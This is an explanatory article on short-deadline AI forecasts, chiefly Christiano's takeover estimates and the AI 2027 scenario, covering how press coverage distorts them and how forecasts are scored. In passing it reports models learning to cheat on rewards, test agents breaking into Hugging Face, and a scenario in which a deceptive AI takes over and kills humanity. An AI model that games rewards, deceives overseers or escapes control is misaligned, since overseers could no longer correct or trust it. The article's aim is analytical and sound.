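# Short-deadline predictions of AI catastrophe and AI milestones: how they are publicised, checked and scored

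## What counts as a short-deadline prediction, and how predictions are scored

A short-deadline prediction is a claim that a stated AI event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, within about five years. As of December 2026, some of the best-known have deadlines only months away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects companies to automate AI research during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. By takeover he means that AI systems overpower governments and humans can no longer stop or correct them. Others reject both the timetable and the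 alarm. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is unlikely to arrive that soon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that AI's performance on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of the influential forecasts. Even among people who worry about takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

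### Milestones and catastrophes

Forecasters use the word "timelines" for the time until very different events. A milestone is a level of AI capability or use, such as a benchmark score or the automation of coding. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or the permanent loss of human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events whose timelines people conflate: a system with particular capabilities exists, AI has some effect in the physical world, the point of no return passes (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), AI has taken over AI research, a takeover is visible, and everybody is dead. The list includes both milestones and catastrophes, and one of the catastrophes, the point of no return, could pass without anybody noticing at the time.

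Getting from a milestone to a catastrophe takes further steps, and each needs its own probability. The AI Futures Project's main milestone for 2027 is the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The group expects AI that beats top experts at virtually every task to follow. Tadepalli's first objection is to that step. The evidence that led so many forecasters to change their predictions in November 2026 was a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, on the pace of work at Anthropic. It covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives no reason to change your mind if you already thought progress would then stall for lack of data from other fields. Takeover is a further step beyond superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Alexander and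 colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in the scenario by early 2028, but misaligned AI moves against humans in 2030 at the earliest, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Christiano estimated the two kinds of event separately, giving maybe one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and about 10% for takeover over the same year. Dividing the second number by the first does not give his probability that superintelligence would lead to takeover, because the first assumes that nobody slows down, while the second seems to allow for a slowdown. He put the risk at full speed "significantly" higher than 10%.

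### Flat predictions and probabilities

"AI will automate coding by 2027" is a flat prediction: it gives an event and a date but no probability. The date is ambiguous, because "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Read literally, the sentence also expresses certainty, which few people who talk this way would defend if pressed. Softer wording can still leave the probability unclear. Christiano began his interview with Patel by speaking of "a reasonable chance" that AI would be far better than humans at almost everything within a year, and he put the figure at about a third only some exchanges later. Until then, a listener could fairly have taken him to mean 10% or 60%.

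A forecaster who gives an event a 35% chance of happening before 1 January 2028, for example, thinks it 65% likely that the event won't happen by then. If it doesn't, a critic would be wrong to say that the forecaster had predicted it for 2027. The forecaster would also be wrong to claim to have predicted the event if it does happen in time.

### Median dates, modal dates and conditions

Most forecasts of a milestone are really a spread of probability over many years, and any single date is a summary of that spread. Here is an invented forecast, made in December 2026, for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher:

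| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 24% |
| 2028 | 16% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
| 2031 | 7% | 68% |
| 2032 | 5% | 73% |
| 2033–2035 | 9% | 82% |
| After 2035, or never | 18% | 100% |

The modal date is the single most likely one, here 2027. The median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, here autumn 2029. This forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 76% chance that the event won't happen that year. An average date can't be calculated, because "never" has no date. In a note added later to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

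The spread is lopsided because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today but could be delayed indefinitely. In a reply to a reader on its blog, the AI Futures Project adds that it expects growth in computing power and human research labour to slow over time, which spreads the probability across more of the later years.

When a forecast is lopsided, its median can recede faster than time passes, which looks suspicious from outside. Suppose 2027 ends without the event. The forecaster removes the first row and rescales the rest, which together held 76% of the probability. The most likely year becomes 2028, and the median moves to early 2031. The median is now about sixteen months later than it was twelve months ago, though the forecaster has learned only that the event did not happen in 2027. Such a shift can come from honest recalculation or from evasion. Readers can tell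 which by checking the whole distribution as it stood on the day of the forecast.

Many of the 2027 forecasts are also conditional, meaning they apply only if something else is true. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose the table above carries the same condition, and the forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at 30% and thinks one would cut the chance of arrival in 2027 from 24% to 4%. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 4%, or 18%, so quoting 24% as the overall chance overstates it by a third. If a slowdown does happen, the conditional forecast is void and isn't scored. Because this could excuse a forecaster from being marked wrong, the condition needs as exact a definition as the event, including how long a pause must last and how many companies must take part.

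### From several years to one

A forecast for three years tells a reader little about next year until somebody converts it. Take a 50% risk within three years and assume that the yearly risk *r* stays constant. The chance of getting through all three years is the chance of getting through one, multiplied by itself twice:

$$(1-r)^3 = 0.5, \qquad r = 1 - \sqrt[3]{0.5} \approx 0.206$$

That is about 21% a year. Dividing 50% by three gives 17%, which is too low: three years at 17% add up to only about 42%. The reason is that each later year's risk applies only to the cases in which nothing has happened yet. At a constant 20.6%, the first year contributes 20.6 percentage points, the second 16.4 and the third 13.0, which makes 50. For a risk *P* over *n* years the general rule is

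$$r = 1 - (1-P)^{1/n}$$

In the other direction, a constant 10% a year comes to 27% over three years and 65% over ten.

The constant rate is an assumption, and probably a bad one for AI takeover, because the people who fear it expect AI systems to become more dangerous as they improve. A forecaster can, without contradiction, put the risk at 10% for the next year and about 50% over three years, if they expect the yearly risk to rise to 20% in the second year and 31% in the third.

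Converting a prediction to a yearly risk requires a probability and a period, and public statements often lack one of them. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk" of takeover within three years, which gives no probability. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, without saying over what period.

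### Resolution

Resolving a prediction means deciding, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether the predicted event happened. A good rule names the event, the deadline and whoever or whatever will settle the question. Predictions about benchmark scores are easy to resolve, but the milestones that matter most are hard, because many of them depend on choices that no company will ever face. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its "automated coder" as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A judge will have to rely on substitutes, such as asking people what they would give up to use AI. Tadepalli reports that when OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use frontier AI rather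 than the older GPT-5.2.

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend as much on the threshold chosen as on the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median number of years forecast by someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. If nobody settles on a definition before the deadline, a forecaster and a critic can each choose one under which they were right.

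### Calibration and the Brier score

Once several forecasts have resolved, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "yes" and "no" and so gives twice these values; it is worth checking which one a publication uses.) Four invented forecasts for the end of a year show the working:

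| Forecast | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes 90% on a named benchmark | 90% | happened (1) | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| A named company releases its next flagship model | 70% | happened (1) | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| An AI system wins a named programming contest | 20% | happened (1) | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Half of firms in an official survey report using AI | 10% | did not happen (0) | 0.1² = 0.01 |

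The squared gaps add up to 0.75, and a quarter of that is about 0.19. Almost all of it comes from the contest. A rival who answers with a flat yes, yes, no, no has three perfect scores and one complete miss. That averages 0.25, the same as answering 50% throughout. With only four questions, though, one result can reverse the ranking. If the AI system had lost the contest, the rival would have scored a perfect 0 and the careful forecaster 0.04.

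Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's average score over many questions. If a forecaster believes that an event is 20% likely, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. Stating 0% gives 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25. Whatever probability a forecaster believes, stating it gives the lowest expected score.

Calibration alone is a weaker test. If 30 of 100 milestones happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not separate likely milestones from unlikely ones, and its Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster gives 25 of them a 90% chance and the other 75 a 10% chance. If the events happen at those rates, this forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so two forecasters can be compared fairly only on the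 same set.

### What a single outcome can show

A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In the programming contest, the forecaster gave the AI system a 20% chance of winning, and it won. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the forecast may still have been right. The score of 0.64 is poor, but even a forecaster with ideal probabilities would get it on a fifth of such questions. A loss wouldn't have shown that 20% was right either, since it would have fitted a forecast of 5% or 40% as well.

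A single outcome can shift the balance of evidence between rival forecasts. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the outcome was three times as likely on the second forecast, so a neutral observer should triple the odds in favour of that forecast. Judging whether one forecaster's probabilities are sound takes many predictions. If ten separate events each have a 20% chance, the probability that none of them happens is still 11%. With twenty events it falls to about 1%, and a run of misses starts to suggest that the forecaster's probabilities were too high. This assumes that the events are independent, which AI milestones mostly aren't. If AI progress slows for a year, twenty milestones can fail together for that one reason, and the twenty misses then provide little more information than a few would.

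The lower the probability a forecaster gave to an event, the more they should worry about their forecast if it happens. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published model-based forecasts of how much AI would be speeding up AI progress. Even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They then read METR's report as implying a speed-up of 1.7 times, and began to look for what was wrong with their model. That seems the right response to a result they had thought so unlikely, though the 1.7 figure is itself an estimate. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Tadepalli expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of it as AI assistance does.

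## Working out what was actually predicted

To score a prediction you need an event, a deadline and a probability. Most people first meet a prediction in a headline, where at least one of these is usually missing. To recover it, go back to the speaker's own words, in a transcript or a recording if there is one, and answer five questions:

1. What is the event? Check especially whether it is something AI would be able to do or something AI would actually do.
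2. What is the deadline? "Within a year" runs from the day the speaker said it, so note that date as well.
3. How likely is it? If the speaker gave no number, keep the words. Anyone who turns "high risk" into 70% has made a new forecast of their own.
4. What does it depend on? A forecast may hold only if companies carry on at full speed, for example.
5. Whose view is it? The speaker may be passing on somebody else's estimate.

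All five answers have to come from the same statement. Someone who talks for several hours will mention several events and several probabilities, and a listener can easily attach the probability of one event to the deadline of another.

### Christiano's lectures and interview

Paul Christiano's statements of November 2026 need this treatment more than most, because he made so many in about a week. He gave three Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November, and Patel published an interview with him on 16 November.

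He opened the first lecture with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, he then explains "AI takeover" and "high risk". After a takeover, he said, even Donald Trump would be no more able to stop the AI systems than an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He declined to put a number on "high risk". He knew of no quantitative model of such an event and no similar past events to count, so any figure is an opinion, and he could imagine people saying 10%, 50% or 90%. He said the risk stays "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, so the three-year claim does not assume a reckless race.

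He then brought the date closer, saying there is "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", although much of the risk lies further out. BetaKit quoted him on the second night as saying "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". He may have said different things on different nights. The second version moves the outer deadline from November 2027 to May 2028. That would matter more if either phrase had a number attached, but "meaningful" and "material" could each mean 2% or 20%. The interview is more useful, because he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. Taken literally, that includes anything above 5.5%, but 10% seems the fair figure to hold him to.

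His one-in-three estimate, for superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, is about a capability. Patel specifies in his introduction that this means superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. An AI system could have that power and never use it, so the predicted capability could arrive without a takeover.

The highest number, "something like a coin flip", is for takeover in a world that builds AI in the fastest and easiest way it can. Christiano said he hoped the real probability was much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest route. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast that republished the lectures, loosened that condition in his introduction. He put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", then spoke of driving it down from 50%. A listener would take that as the risk on the present course.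 Wiblin admires Christiano and had the transcript in front of him, so a condition can be lost without hostility or haste.

Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Newspapers liked that claim, but it has no deadline. It compares AI accidents with heart disease, cancer and every other cause of death, and the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

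Christiano expects the systems to become much more capable after the first year, so by "high risk" of takeover he presumably means more than the 27% that a constant 10% a year would give. This is an inference, as he didn't give that figure himself.

### His reasons

Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same dangers in 2016. Christiano bases his deadline on the speed of AI research. AI systems do a growing share of AI development, which rapidly increases the labour available for it. He says AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than had been made in the previous decade, and BetaKit reports that he asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. He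 took METR's November report on Anthropic as a sign that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in six to 12 months. He said the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was expecting slower progress than occurred.

The rest of the argument is about control. Training rewards AI models for high scores, so they learn to cheat, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also doubts that companies would be able to stop, because their security is so weak that someone could steal a dangerous model while its developer was holding it back, and the developer would then be racing the thief.

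Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but expects many people to balk at the step from an incident like the Hugging Face break-in to an irreversible loss of control. He says such an incident could end better if the AI stopped once it got its high score, if it held back because of the risks, or if people noticed while undoing the damage was still practical. For these reasons, a reader who accepts everything Christiano says about the pace of research could still put the chance of takeover within a year well below 10%.

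### What the press did with it

Within days, newspapers and websites in several countries were running a story about a three-year deadline. *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, from the Romanian news channel Digi24, opened with the claim that superintelligent AI will take over the world in the next three years and kill people unless somebody stops it. The article credited the story to The Telegraph and quoted Christiano several paragraphs later, including his words "high risk".

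Digi24's opening line overstates Christiano's claim, even with the condition "unless somebody stops it". His three-year claim already allowed for realistic efforts to reduce the danger. For a world that made no effort, he gave even odds, whereas "will" implies certainty. The line also makes death part of the predicted event. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he considered takeover a disaster even if everyone survived.

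The Russian broadcaster TVC went further in *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с отчаянным предупреждением*, whose headline ends "It will take over the world in three years!" Hinton is the "godfather of AI" who gives the headline's "desperate warning". Again citing The Telegraph, TVC describes him as convinced that superintelligent AI will kill humanity within that time if nobody stops it. The article does not name Christiano, and it mentions risks only when recalling Hinton's earlier warnings. TVC kept the three-year deadline but changed the speaker, changed the event from takeover to extinction, and replaced an unquantified risk with near certainty.

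Other outlets kept "could" or "risk" but changed something else. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* credits the warning to Hinton in its headline, then quotes Christiano saying it. Both HeadTopics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years* and Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) change the event to extinction, though the blog adds at the end that these are assessments of possible risks, not established predictions. The blog also gives dates that are a week too late for the lectures and the summit that followed, an error that is harmless with a three-year deadline but would matter more with a one-month deadline.

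Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, was more careful but made a subtler mistake. Myle reported Christiano's definition of takeover and his remark that no quantitative model exists, but also wrote that Christiano had called the three-year risk something like a coin flip under rapid development. Christiano mentioned the coin flip a minute or so after the three years and may well have had the same period in mind, but he did not say so. Joining the two remarks produces a 50% forecast, due in November 2029, that Christiano never made.

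The headline on Patel's interview is more accurate than any of these: "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Its "could" qualifies the timing, and its "can" refers to a capability. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarised the same interview by writing that a swarm of AI agents may plausibly escape, spread and overthrow the US government within six to 12 months. His summary is about the takeover itself. Christiano did say there was a severe risk of a takeover in that time, so Häggström was not misquoting him. Still, people who read only Patel's headline would expect a different event by the same date than people who read only Häggström's summary.

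If governments are still in charge in November 2029, that will prove TVC's version false but count only slightly against Christiano's. Suppose "high risk" meant 30% and a sceptic had put the risk at 1%. Three years without a takeover would be about 1.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.99/0.70), which is weak evidence for that view.

### From Toronto to Dublin

Hinton became the supposed source of the three-year claim partly because of remarks he made on the evening of the last lecture. He was used to frightening others by telling them that AI would get smarter than humans, possibly within 10 years. Then he went to Christiano's lectures and heard, as Linda Ikeji's Blog quotes him, that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". He called that terrifying and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it on the Friday.

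The 18-month figure is Christiano's, and it matches the outer limit that BetaKit reported from the second lecture. Hinton repeated it with "might" and gave no probability. He also made the predicted event less clear, because "this stuff" refers back to AI becoming smarter than people, whereas Christiano's figure was about a risk of takeover. HeadTopics then wrote that Hinton himself had "concluded" that the threat might materialise within 18 months.

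His own range seems to be longer. In an article of 15 November, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports him saying on the American television programme Firing Line that AI could surpass human intelligence in three to 10 years. He also endorsed other researchers' estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. He may have recorded the programme before he heard Christiano, so his remarks don't prove that the lectures left his view unchanged.

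Hinton spoke to the European Union's leaders in Dublin on Friday 13 November. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), it was the first EU leaders' summit devoted to AI, and he shared the opening session with Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reports that Hinton gave them a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, said afterwards that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said he had set out "enormous risks" from "runaway AI". Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ* also quotes her as saying that he urged Europe to take the lead in building a global system of governance. In these reports, neither politician mentioned 18 months, three years or any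 probability. Hinton may have given the figure at the summit, but in public the leaders repeated a policy request and a general warning of danger, neither of which can be checked against a deadline.

### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's older estimate of 10% to 20% seven weeks before the lectures, so he was not responding to the 18-month figure. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that the 10% was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful, partly because they might scare young people away from college, and described the doomsayers' track record as "horrible". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) covers the same objection.

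The estimate Huang attacked does badly on the five questions. Neither outlet gives a deadline, and they describe very different events. Scribner describes societal collapse, while Freedom Bunker describes AI wiping out humanity after escaping human control. Huang is right that no research produced the number. Hinton had himself told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess".

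According to Mediafax's *Șeful Nvidia spune că sunt „0% șanse*, Huang himself told CBS News that there was a "0%" chance of 2030 being the end of the world. No research produced that figure either, and it expresses complete certainty. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's argument that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, which counts against both men's figures. Hinton also pointed out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. That is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong. Huang's strongest argument is his complaint about track records, because anyone can test it against predictions whose deadlines have passed.

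### Shlegeris's 20%

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made one of the most alarming statements of the same month in a long post responding to the AI Futures Project's new forecast. He saw a very real possibility, "maybe 20%", that within a year problems with misaligned AI would "prevent you from going about life normally" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). He wrote that you might be dead or enslaved, or caught up in collateral damage, for instance because someone had released bioweapons or major wars had begun.

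The deadline is about 10 November 2027, the probability is "maybe" 20%, and the prediction is unconditional. The predicted event covers far more than extinction. A war between states over AI would count if misaligned AI caused it and it upended your life, even if there was no AI takeover and most of humanity survived. Shlegeris could therefore hold his 20% estimate and still give extinction within the year a probability of only a few per cent.

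His figure is twice Christiano's 10% for takeover within a year, but the two men don't necessarily disagree, because either event could happen without the other. A war or an engineered epidemic could wreck ordinary life while humans stayed in control. After a takeover, people could keep shopping and going to work for a while, even though their governments no longer decided anything.

The sentence would be easy to judge in most outcomes. If life in November 2027 is much as it was in November 2026, the event did not happen. The wording makes some other outcomes harder to judge. Shlegeris wrote "you", but a regional war could end normal life for some of his readers while others noticed only higher prices. He also wrote "misalignment", so it is unclear whether a catastrophe would count if terrorists caused it with a bioweapon they had built with the help of an obedient AI system.

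Wennerberg's essay also gives a small example of how such claims get exaggerated. After quoting Shlegeris in full, Wennerberg imagines how he would feel if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. Shlegeris had not given a probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the other researcher Wennerberg quotes, had put it at more than 10% over a decade. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year.

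His main complaint is that safety researchers obscure a terrifying message with dry qualifiers. He may be right that this makes the message less persuasive, but the qualifiers include the predicted event and its probability, and without them nobody could check the claim in November 2027.

### The same year, different events

People use "timelines" to mean different things, which is partly why these statements are so easy to confuse. Mowshowitz lists six meanings, ranging from the existence of a capable system to everybody's death. Someone who expects AI research to be automated in 2027 and someone who expects a visible takeover in 2027 will both say "2027", and may believe they agree. The AI Futures Project's forecast for that year is about automated research, but Shlegeris responded to it with odds on whether ordinary life would continue.

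Two people can also seem to disagree when both of their predictions could come true. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Huang says that 2030 will not be the end of the world.

Mowshowitz forecasts the events separately. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and he calls passing the point of no return that year a realistic possibility "although unlikely". He also thinks that superintelligence would follow quickly once AI could do AI research. People who share that view can talk loosely about "timelines" because they expect the main events to arrive close together. A listener who expects years or decades between them will hear a much more extreme claim than the speaker may have intended.

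Each period in the table below runs from the date of the statement, or from publication where the exact day is uncertain. The table omits the 18-month figure attributed to Hinton because it was Christiano's.

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Date for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | "high risk" | None; allows for realistic policy responses | 9 November 2029 |
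| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | "meaningful risk" | None stated | 9 November 2027 |
| Christiano, second lecture | AI takeover | 6 to 18 months | "material risk" | None stated | 10 May 2028 |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated; significantly higher at full speed | Mid-November 2027 |
| Christiano, interview | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 year | Maybe 1 in 3 | Development does not slow | Mid-November 2027 |
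| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | None given | "something like a coin flip" | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI stops you from living normally (death, enslavement, war, bioweapons) | 1 year | Maybe 20% | None stated | About 10 November 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated | End of 2027 |
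| Hinton, on Firing Line | AI smarter than humans | 3 to 10 years | None given | None clearly stated | November 2036 |
| Hinton, endorsing others | Human extinction through AI | 10 years | Over 10% | None stated | November 2036 |
| Hinton, older estimate | Human extinction or societal collapse, depending on the report | None given | 10% to 20% | None stated | None |
| Huang | End of the world | By 2030 | 0% | None stated | End of 2030 |

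## Following a prediction through its publicity: AI 2027

Newspapers changed Christiano's three-year claim within days, while the claims in *AI 2027* changed over a year and a half. The changes to *AI 2027* are easier to trace because its authors had stated their own dates before the scenario appeared and have revised them publicly since.

### The story and its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The scenario is a story with dated events about OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive in theory but bungle ordinary tasks. By early 2026, AI is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. China's government brings the country's AI researchers into one national project to catch up. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's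 algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over all coding in March 2027 and surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of the year. AI 2027 calls this an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does the research faster. By this point the United States and China are racing each other, and both cut corners on safety.

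AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the AI Futures Project summarises on the scenario's website, the US uses its superintelligent AI to build up industry and robots rapidly. The AI is deceiving everyone, and in mid-2030, once there are enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US centralises its computing power and brings in outside overseers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The scenario therefore has AI overtaking people in 2027, with extinction about two and a half years later in the race ending only.

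### What the authors believed in April 2025

The authors' median forecasts are mostly for the arrival of AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) and use as their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted by AI Futures Project on 27 January 2026, gives his and Kokotajlo's past medians. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. So when the scenario came out in April, he already thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. Lifland's median that month was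 2031.

The team kept the title anyway. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the team's drafts as a story, explained in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that the title would be "annoying to change". He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He and others on the team had even later medians, so he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was perhaps a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The title is consistent with these later medians because the mode of a lopsided forecast can fall well before its median.

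The scenario's own pages were less clear. The foreword calls the story the authors' "best guess". A box partway through describes the progress AI makes over 2027 as "roughly our median guess", but adds that it could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. The authors probably meant that their median estimate for how long this progress would take, once it began, was one year, but a reader could easily think 2027 was their median date. They added their note about modes and medians only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the launch. But they had stressed their uncertainty from the start, calling the task impossible and comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

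People have also argued over what the authors mean by "mode". In the thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one commenter claimed that the authors had always described the scenario as faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that the scenario was faster than their median but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. Another commenter said that, as he had heard Kokotajlo explain it, the team found its "mode" by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. That fits the foreword, in which the authors say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

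The commenter worried that a story built from the most likely version of each step would end too early. In an invented example, a story has four stages, and each one independently takes three months (40% likely), six months (30%) or a year (30%). An author who picks the most likely length for each stage will write a story that lasts one year. But the chance that all four stages take three months is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The most likely total is two years, at 18%, about seven times as likely as one year.

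It's hard to tell how much this affected *AI 2027*. The scenario came with two versions of a numerical model, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", so the date did not rest on the story alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to give the most likely answer on the high-level questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

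### From the launch post to a local column

Alexander's post left out very little of the prediction. It gave Kokotajlo's median and mode, mentioned his colleagues' later dates, and described what would happen with misaligned AI and with aligned AI. He wrote that misaligned AI "could" move against humans as early as 2030.

Patel's podcast created a different confusion, because listeners could mistake *AI 2027* for Scott Alexander's prediction. Alexander appeared with Kokotajlo because he hoped his fame would make people listen to Kokotajlo. In a later note, preserved on a wiki page called *AI Futures Project*, he wrote that he didn't work for the group and only rewrote some of its drafts, and that going on the podcast had probably made him look more central than he was. He decided to stop writing for its blog.

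The New York Times, which had covered Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI the year before, brought the scenario to a much wider public. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report based on a Guardian article, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview when he was talking about the AI arms race with China. That race is a large part of the scenario, but people can believe in it without believing in 2027 or the extinction ending, so even if Vance had the scenario in mind, we can't tell whether he accepted its timetable.

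By July the extinction ending was being reported as the forecast. A columnist in Cityview (2025), a local paper in Des Moines, Iowa, told readers that AI "will outthink us, then kill us, the report predicts". The columnist quoted the bioweapons passage accurately, including its date of mid-2030, but "predicts" was misleading. AI 2027 has two endings, and the columnist presented one of them as what will happen, with no probability attached. Newspapers had made the same change to Christiano's "high risk", but they had to reword his claim to do so. Here an accurate quotation was enough, because a story states its events as fact, and a paragraph copied from it leaves out the uncertainty expressed elsewhere.

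### How the dates moved

In a November 2025 post on X, Kokotajlo agreed that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He wrote that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a bit, and that his current answer was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

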